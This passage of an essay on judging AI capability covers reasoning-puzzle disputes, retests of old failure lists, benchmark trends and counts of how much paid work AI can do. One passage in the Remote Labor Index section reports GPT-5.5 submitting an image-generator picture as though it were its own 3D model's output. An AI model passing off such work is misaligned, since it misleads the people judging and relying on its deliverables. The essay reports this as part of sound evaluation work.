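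*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days. It blamed the design of the tests and made three main objections, which varied widely in quality.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the Apple team had tested those sizes and marked the models wrong. The team later dropped those sizes, and pointed out that models had mostly failed by the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Lawsen went too far in claiming that models scored zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, because the reply quoted no output in which a model did so.

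Lawsen also argued that Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk one about 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. Failures above 12 disks were therefore meaningless, and the Apple team removed those too. But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens. An early version of the reply seemed to explain that collapse by assuming that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. Readers noticed that they didn't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation.

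The corrected reply suggested instead that models stop early by choice, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but it doesn't explain illegal moves, and the Apple team found that on eight-disk puzzles the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

Small slips could have added up over a long solution. Lawsen notes that even 99.99% accuracy per token gives less than a 37% chance of 10,000 correct tokens in a row. But if slips were equally likely at every move, and half of all attempts had gone wrong by move 40, a model would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that size almost every time, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzles grew. The Apple team also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its word choice switched off, and it still collapsed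 at eight disks. In Blocks World, though, the same change moved the collapse from 30 blocks to 4, which makes it hard to treat the collapse point as a fixed limit on a model's ability.

Lawsen's last objection was that models could solve the 15-disk puzzle by writing a short program to print the moves. They did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team answered that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, and compared using tools to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. Forbidding the program is reasonable when testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, but someone who just wants the puzzle solved has no reason to do so.

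Later work supports parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they worked in stages, but solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers excluded impossible cases. River Crossing puzzles of that size need almost no planning, however. They are solvable only with a boat for at least four, which lets one pair ferry the others over one pair at a time without ever separating an actor from their agent. Moving a hundred pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but it is easier to plan than moving three pairs with a boat for two, which is a tightly constrained puzzle.

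*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, and again describes errors on Tower of Hanoi building up to a sharp collapse. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the original paper's, that these models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures without tools, even when they had the method. It doesn't establish a general inability to reason. The original study also compared models with one another rather than with people, who might also struggle to write out 255 moves without a mistake.

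### Can testing prove that an ability is absent?

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen, who was experimenting with the early language model GPT-3, argued that sampling, or getting a model to produce answers, can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but after a failure a different prompt might still draw it out, and nobody can try every prompt.

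This is good advice, but the asymmetry depends on how often systems with and without the ability pass the test. The table uses invented pass rates and starts from an even chance that a system has the ability:

| Test | Passes with the ability | Passes without it | Belief in the ability after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task, ordinary prompt | 70% | 2% | 97% | 23% |
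| Task whose answer may be in the training data | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| New task, strong elicitation | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Gwern's rule fits the first row, where a success nearly settles the question and a failure leaves real doubt. In the second row, a success proves much less, because the system may have remembered the answer. Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that tests designed for people can mislead when a machine can memorise, retrieve something similar or exploit a shortcut. The success with the 15-disk program belongs in the second row, since a model could produce a textbook program without working anything out.

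The last row shows the effect of good elicitation. If testers have worked hard to get the best from a system, and a capable system would almost always pass, a failure is as informative as a success. It still doesn't strictly prove that the system lacks the ability, but there is no strict proof that Nim couldn't learn grammar either.

### What strange failures reveal

Even when a system's average score is high, the pattern of its failures can also be informative. Suppose a person and a program each misclassify 100 of the same 1,000 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about ten. If they shared 80, they would probably find the same things difficult. Their scores are the same in both cases, so only the pattern of errors can show whether they work alike. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports a similar argument from the psychologist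 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who think that human-level accuracy at recognising objects is remarkably weak evidence that networks recognise them as people do.

Mitchell's own work with Martha Lewis provides an example. Language models had matched or beaten average human performance on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, the models did worse, and the pair concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Both sides may be partly right. Trouble with counting is weak evidence that a model can't handle analogies, but people coped with the rearranged alphabet, so the failure showed a difference between how models and people work.

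In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguished the scientific question of whether people think the way AI models do from the engineering question of whether making the models larger will produce better AI. Strange failures are mainly evidence about the scientific question.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing an ability because the machine's method differs from ours. A model can add if its method is general, however unfamiliar, but not if it has only memorised a huge table of sums, because the table doesn't help with a new sum. Strange failures matter most for judging capability when they suggest memorisation. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs. The researchers suspected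 that River Crossing is rarer online. That would mean the model's success depended partly on familiarity, which you couldn't see from its average score.

### When a failure is informative

A failure is good evidence of a limit when it happens repeatedly under the same conditions. The Apple team's 25 trials per puzzle provide this kind of evidence, but a screenshot of a single failure doesn't.

The failure should also persist after rewording, more computation and a better harness. If one of these changes removes it, whether it still counts as evidence depends on the claim. The Tower of Hanoi failure persisted when researchers supplied the method but disappeared when models could answer with a program. It is therefore evidence about unaided execution, but little evidence about what a model can do with ordinary software.

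If a failure persists across model generations, that is further evidence, because a quirk of one model's training is a less likely explanation. Trouble with reading clocks persisted across generations up to March 2026, although the older and newer models took different tests.

A failure is more informative when researchers know its cause, because they can then predict where else it will occur. *LEAD* (2026) looks for the cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures by giving models the strategy and asking for the position of the disks after every move, which separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks. It also tests models on one move at a time, showing them only the current position. If models fail because they lose track over a long solution, they should do much better on single moves, and they should have similar trouble with any long task that requires them to keep the current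 state in mind.

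## How have past lists of AI failures held up?

A repeatable, well-understood failure can still be poor evidence about current AI if the system that failed is obsolete. Samuel Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that his fellow language researchers often overlooked this. Underclaiming means reporting a system, or the state of the art, as weaker than the evidence shows.

### Old failures cited as current limits

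Bowman's clearest case involves a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled programs but not people. The best program they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, but 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77 on those versions, making about half as many errors. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

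Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None looked at a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar design, scored 96%. Some delay is unavoidable because careful analysis takes time, but anyone who reads a single year's papers will compare the newest models' successes with the weaknesses of models two or three years older.

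Bowman also criticized adversarial filtering, the practice of building a test from items that current models get wrong. If researchers keep only the items a model fails, that model will score zero, however rare its mistakes were. He points out that one could build such a test against a careful person too, because people disagree about many of the answers. Such a test may help developers find weaknesses, but its score doesn't measure how much a model can do.

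His main remedy is a rule of thumb that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately proposed no matching rule for successes, because developers usually repeat successful tests on each new generation of models but rarely repeat failed ones. He also wanted software to rerun old analyses on new models, and better benchmarks, because good scores so often end in disappointment that people reasonably distrust them.

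Bowman thought researchers underclaimed because they were overcorrecting for hype. Readers of an early draft accepted his examples but doubted that explanation, because academics also underclaim in fields without hype. A researcher who proposes a new method has an obvious reason to make the old one look bad. One reader cited Delphi, a model that makes moral judgments. Its creators advertised 91% accuracy against 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% once its prompt included a few examples. Bowman conceded that his account had been too charitable. If the readers were right, underclaiming would continue even if companies stopped exaggerating.

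### Marcus's examples

The best-known lists of failures come from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In January 2020 he published simple prompts that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, answered wrongly. It added one trophy to two and got five, and it wrote that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Marcus concluded it was time to consider different approaches to AI. That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list for GPT-3. In one example, the model wrote that a spoonful of grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice would kill the drinker.

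In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted five to seven correct answers to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and gave the new version four and a half out of six on the GPT-3 list. He added that Marcus might still be right about the limits of such models, but argued that none of these examples had revealed them.

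Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded by rerunning their whole list, including the prompts that GPT-3 had originally got right:

| Year | Tests | Successes | Failures | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

GPT-3's answers were less bizarre in 2022 than in 2020, but its success rate had risen only slightly, and chance could easily explain the difference. Some answers had got worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

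Davis and Marcus explained the discrepancy by noting that Alexander had tested only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model that never improves has a 50% chance of answering each of 80 prompts correctly. It will fail about 40 on the first run. If only those 40 are rerun, it will get about 20 right, which looks like dramatic progress. But about 20 of the original successes would also fail if rerun.

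The original list was also selective. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports all 157 results, which is more than most critics or enthusiasts do. But Marcus and Davis had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled well without recording how many. The 45% success rate therefore doesn't show how often GPT-3 succeeds on ordinary questions.

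GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and this time the improvement was too large to be due to chance. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it correctly answered all 15 of the prompts Alexander had quoted. A model with a 50% chance on each would do that about once in 33,000 attempts. Contamination is a more serious worry, since the prompts had been online for years and may have been in GPT-4's training data. One reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, but that is a very small sample.

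Marcus had already responded to results like these in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, where he wrote that the examples were only illustrations and that fixing them left the general problems in place. He offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He would probably have won, but that would have proved little, because even a very reliable model will produce lots of failures if testers try enough prompts. A better bet would have specified a set of questions and a failure rate.

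By 2025 Marcus was also making the mistake Bowman had warned about. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes how he gave the free version of ChatGPT, which ran the nine-month-old GPT-4o, jobs such as listing every American state with its population and income. It left out several states. The post reports that o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, made none of the errors Marcus had reported when given the same jobs. Marcus's results were fair evidence about what most users were getting for free, but not about the best AI available.

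### A three-year bet about pictures

In June 2022, Alexander also made a bet with a reader called Vitor about programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. The best of them, DALL-E 2, kept attaching features to the wrong thing. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut wore the lipstick. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. Vitor thought a real solution would be as hard as building general AI, because the program would need an internal model of the world.

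They agreed on five descriptions, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. A program would get ten tries at each. If at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail for three of the descriptions by June 2025, Alexander would win $100. His own account, Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives these results:

| Date | Program | Descriptions drawn correctly | Judge |
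|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Edwin Chen's data-labelling team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Alexander had claimed victory after three months, but he withdrew the claim after his readers objected and Chen's professional graders agreed with them. Gwern Branwen, the agreed judge, confirmed the win in 2025, after deciding that a basketball that looked orange counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

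The terms were lenient, because a program that draws a scene correctly only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Alexander admits that some of the earlier hits looked like coincidence, but says that 4o produced all its winning pictures on the first try.

The result refutes the prediction that programs would fail these prompts, but Vitor's explanation is harder to test. Perhaps 4o has something like the internal model he thought necessary, or perhaps the task doesn't require one. Alexander reports that 4o still failed on a longer description that combined the fox, the lipstick, the basketball, the raven and a newspaper with a headline. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admits that he can't prove the comparison and that the program can access the prompt throughout.

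### Bicycles and eclipses

Davis has kept rerunning old tests, including those that AI had passed, and his records give a more balanced picture than either side's anecdotes. In July 2025 he repeated 17 drawing requests, with three chances at each, and described the results in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). ChatGPT had failed 11 of them in November 2024 and now failed four. It could draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but not an aeroplane with an eagle's wings instead of its own. It also couldn't draw a bicycle without wheels, because it kept getting the chain wrong.

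The remaining failures mostly involved the parts of objects and how they fit together. Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don't ride this bike*, trace that weakness back to 2022, when other faults, such as six-fingered people, were already becoming rarer. The weakness may persist. The blogger Will Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, has asked a series of programs to remove one particular leg from a spider, and the newest one he tried removed the wrong leg. One person's favourite prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the weakness is shrinking slowly.

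Davis's astronomy problems date back to at least 2012, when he proposed several questions that need only a simple picture of the solar system, such as whether a lunar eclipse can ever happen the day before a solar one. It can't, because a lunar eclipse requires a full moon and a solar eclipse requires a new moon, and the two are about two weeks apart. After GPT-3 appeared, he judged that his article would stay relevant for years or decades. He doubted that a language model would find the answer written down anywhere or be able to work it out.

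In 2022 he and Marcus also asked GPT-3 what an astronaut on the Moon would see looking at the Earth during a solar eclipse. GPT-3 described a black disk where the Sun should be. The astronaut would actually see a sunlit Earth with the Moon's small shadow crossing it. Davis and Aaronson's *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023) included eight multiple-choice questions of this kind among 105 new problems in science and mathematics. GPT-4 solved 47 or 53 of the 105, depending on which plug-in it could use.

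A year later, in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, Davis (2024) gave the same 105 problems to an early reasoning model. It solved 90, but it still missed about half of the eclipse questions and often failed on problems that required spatial reasoning. Davis's forecast of years or decades now looks too cautious for problems of this type in general, but his judgment about which ones would be hardest held up well, at least until 2024.

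### From launch to near-perfect scores

Benchmarks are a more reliable record than reruns of famous prompts, because their creators fix the tasks and scoring in advance. The researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Leading models scored about 5% on them that year and about 80% in late 2024, according to *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay on progress in AI. ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025, and the best models took about a year to approach human level on it.

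The later scores in the table come from two reports by the ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | At launch | Later score | Change of tasks or method |
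|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (2019) | 97.5%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The launch figure is approximate |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC Prize's standard harness; 99.9% in one with features OpenAI designed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 50 problems at launch, 43 after corrections |

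When *Summits and Goalposts* appeared, GPT-5.5 was scoring 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, so a list of things AI can't do could have included the benchmark's interactive puzzles. The list would have been accurate for a few months, until models improved. Such rapid gains can't be typical of everything AI fails at, because developers can train models far more easily on puzzles and mathematics problems, which have clear right answers, than on tasks like putting a child to bed.

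### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have also been wrong, and for longer. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

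The chess forecast was right about what machines could eventually do but badly wrong about when. Alexander's bet was off by less. He expected it to take a few months, and it took nearly three years. When an item drops off a list of failures, critics who called it impossible were wrong, but enthusiasts who gave an early date may have been wrong too. Self-driving cars, for example, missed their promised dates for years before driverless taxis became common in some cities.

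Doubters can also be too confident about why a system fails. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* (2022), Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. But he argued that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief because the program had no way to represent intentions. People now use its successors for both, and nobody had to add a separate system for representing intentions first. Either the models learned enough about intentions from text, or the jobs required less than Pinker thought.

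### Extrapolating from what AI can do now

Many forecasters assume that future AI will do what present AI does, only better. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) argues that this assumption works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a table of AI uses, such as tagging photos and transcribing speech, that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in Harvard Business Review in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people mentioned first.

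Economists made similar mistakes. In an influential 2013 study of jobs at risk from computers, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Language models now do many tasks without anyone writing such rules or even understanding how the models do them. A later school of economists called AI a "prediction machine" just before systems that generate text and pictures came to dominate the field.

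Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Automating them would be worth the cost in about 23% of those cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks.
3. Automation would save 30% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is about half their total cost, so they would become 15% cheaper.
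4. A task that costs 15% less yields 1/0.85, or about 17.6% more, for the same money.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%.

Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a world that gets "LLMs, but better". He objects to holding the share of tasks AI can affect at 20% for a decade. If that share were 60% and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 2.4%. If automation also became worthwhile in half of those cases, it would be about 5.3%. The original estimate may still prove close, because companies can be very slow to use what AI can do, but a list of what AI couldn't do in 2024 is a weak reason to expect that.

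For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that a machine of modest size can do them. He estimates that current computers already match the brain's processing power and the amount of computation in 30 years of human learning, and that there is enough data for most tasks, but developers still lack an equally good learning method. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations, while AI developers may have used up to 10³⁰ so far. There are 15 tenfold increases between those figures, and he expects developers to complete three of them by 2030. If each increase is equally likely to be the one that yields the method, the chance of human-level AI by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then suggests that the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

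This calculation is much weaker than Erdil's criticism of extrapolation because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the steps are equally likely, which little evidence supports. Still, he has shown that we can't judge how hard a task will be to automate from the fact that AI can't do it now.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named high scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Another answer was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. By 2021 Bowman could cite a score of 96% by the language model DeBERTa on a version of the Winograd test. Household robots have improved much more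 slowly.

The challenge is hard because it requires a date and a modest task, which can easily prove the forecaster wrong. Most lists of failures have neither. The claim that AI can't plan a wedding becomes a prediction only when the person making it says when they expect AI to manage one and how they would judge the result.

### Moved goalposts and poor tests

When an AI system passes a test, its critics often say that the test didn't measure intelligence after all. Sometimes they're right. *Summits and Goalposts* offers a way to tell, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, which is to check whether a revised theory predicts anything new. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe added circles to the planets' paths after each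 observation that didn't fit, but predicted nothing new.

By this standard, a critic may replace a test if they state which ability the new one is meant to measure and why it is missing, and make a prediction that could fail. The essay says the ARC-AGI series meets this standard because each version tests named abilities that the previous one left out. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, requires exploring an unfamiliar environment and working out the goal. A critic who decides that the puzzles never mattered, and names no other test, is just defending a conclusion they already held.

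Testers can also check whether a test was a poor proxy by rewording its questions. If a model scores well on questions about everyday facts but fails the reworded versions, the score was misleading, and it is reasonable to change one's mind about the test. If the model also passes the reworded questions and new ones of the same kind, it has at least part of the ability.

Marcus has a better defence against the charge of moving the goalposts than his opponents usually allow. He says he hasn't moved them since *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, and the broad categories of reasoning he complains about have stayed much the same. But he never said how reliable a model must be in each category before he would concede. A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suggested that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark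 on which they keep failing.

Another reader there defended critics more generally, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of flexible human intelligence, so people can only keep naming important abilities that a system lacks. This argument is a good reason not to call a system generally intelligent yet. It doesn't support Marcus's stronger conclusion in 2020 that the failures were a sign to consider different approaches, because many of the failures soon disappeared in larger models of the same kind. Later systems test his view less cleanly, since developers have added extra training in reasoning and the use of outside tools.

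### Which lists people remember

These cases are weak evidence that nearly every failure on a list will soon disappear, because people mostly retell the lists whose failures have since been fixed. Alexander wrote a long post when he won his bet, but few people write one to report that a program still can't do what it couldn't do last year.

This can greatly distort the record. Suppose critics list 100 failures and later models fix 60 of them. If someone writes about half of the fixed ones but only one in twenty of the others, readers will see 30 stories about failures that were fixed and two about failures that remain. They will think that 94% of the list was fixed, when the true figure is 60%. Stories about optimists are skewed in the same way, because Simon's wild forecast is much better known than his colleagues' cautious ones.

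Bowman noticed a bias in the other direction. Researchers seldom retest old failures, so papers may still cite many that newer models no longer make. Nobody knows which bias is larger. Finding out would require collecting every failure that critics listed in a given year, including the obscure ones, and testing them all on current models. Davis's reruns come closest, but they cover only his and Marcus's examples, which were designed to be hard.

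## How is the share of tasks at human level counted, and what do the counts show?

Several groups have tried to measure what share of paid work AI systems can do, which retesting old failures can't show. Their headline figures range from below 1% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from how they counted.

### The formula and its four choices

The share is the total weight of the tasks on which a system meets a stated human standard, divided by the total weight of all the tasks:

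share = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task *i*, and sᵢ is 1 if the system meets the standard on that task and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the share is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks.

Suppose a hypothetical job has 100 tasks. Testers can set up only 60 of them, because the other 40 involve meetings and site visits. The system meets the standard on 45. That is 75% of the tested tasks, or 45% of all tasks if the untested ones count as failures. If those 45 tasks take an hour each and the other 55 take four hours each, the 45 tasks make up 17% of the job's 265 hours.

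The figures of 45% and 17% are minimums, since the system might be able to do some of the 40 tasks nobody tried. If it could do all of them, it would reach 85% of tasks and 77% of working time. Repeating the same 60 tests would not narrow these ranges.

Anyone who uses the formula has to choose which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, which people set the standard, and how good and reliable the work must be. An AI's report might, for example, be better than a new recruit's but worse than one by a specialist with fourteen years' experience.

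The share of tasks a system can do depends on how reliably it must do them. A system with an average success rate of 60% might do 60 of the 100 tasks every time and the rest never, or it might do every task 60% of the time. If a task counts only when the system gets it right at least nine times in ten, the share is 60% in the first case and zero in the second. Most published counts use the average success rate, which is the same in both cases.

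### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

The broadest count across real occupations comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers.

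The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and weren't told that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer just met the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits.

| Standard | Answers that met it, all 41 models | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
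|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker's (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

The 60% is an average that includes small and outdated models. For the best models at each date, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The projections extend this trend to 2030, which is a long way to extrapolate from little more than a year of data. Mertens and colleagues treat the projections as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may not last.

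They also asked whether AI improves like a "crashing wave", which suddenly makes one group of tasks feasible, or like a "rising tide", which lifts success on everything a little. The answer depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *T* as the number of minutes a person needs, they estimated:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T*)))

This gives success rates of 68% for ten-minute tasks, 62% for 100-minute tasks and 55% for 1,000-minute tasks. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to data from METR, a research group that had tested models mainly on software and research tasks, the slope was four times as steep. A curve that steep, with the same 62% at 100 minutes, would fall from 83% at ten minutes to 35% at 1,000 minutes. On a steep curve, a modest improvement can turn all the tasks in a range of lengths from likely failures into likely successes.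 Mertens and colleagues found instead that newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so progress was broad rather than abrupt.

The design of the scenarios may explain some of this flatness. Each was about 150 words long and contained all the information needed, and answers could be at most 700 words. A week-long job probably loses much of its difficulty when compressed that far. But Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could have hurt the answers to long tasks, which would have made the curve too steep.

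Models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of answers scored 7 or more, and worst in law, where 49.8% did. The study tested only work that a model could do in writing, so these figures don't show whether AI is better at physical repairs than at legal work. This sampling matters even more for the headline figure of 60%. GPT-4 screened the O\*NET tasks and kept 62.6% of them. If the rest count as failures, and the tested tasks are typical of those that passed, the 60% falls to about 38%. Even that is generous, since most of the tasks that passed were only partly written work.

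The study's scale places "minimally sufficient" work below that of an average employee. The 49.7% figure is therefore closer to the share of tasks that AI does as well as people. But the raters scored only AI answers, so nobody knows how often an experienced worker's answer to the same scenario would have earned a 7 or an 8.

### Against a professional's own work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did include human work in its comparison. It covers the 44 mostly computer-based occupations that account for the most pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

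For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by the human and an AI, and said which was better or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, since models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the top rate was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro.

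GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate of 74% is above human level, which on this measure is about 57%. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called 14% of their contests ties, as they did with GPT-5.2 Pro, each professional would win 43% and tie 14%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its contests and lost only 26%, so the graders clearly preferred its work to the professionals'. Their preferences were noisy, however, since two graders in the original study agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

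The result applies to tasks that came with full context and didn't require proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversation with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. But GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the prompt told it to check its work carefully, so the basic set-up had understated what it could do.

### Whole freelance projects

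*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure for work that people also do on computers. It covers 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people by the job. The projects include animations, 3D product models, architectural drawings, music and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was almost 29 hours.

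AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators then judged, by majority vote, whether the result was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Manus, the best agent in the first results, passed on six projects, a rate of 2.5%. Evaluators rated 45.6% of all AI submissions as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Some agents submitted eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes.

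Weighting projects by their dollar value changes the share completed and can change how the systems rank. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its share by value was 1.2%, about half its automation rate. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the true share would probably lie between about 12% and 21%, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance.

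Some of it may come from better testing, though. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours per project, over 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. According to Brand and Burnham, the original time limit was one hour. The budget also rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

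The choice of judge can matter as much as the set-up. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the 6.25% that people had accepted. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from its own crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

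### Why one count says 74% and another says 4%

The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already existed when Brand and Burnham compared the best scores in February 2026, so newer models alone don't explain it. They also included APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law.

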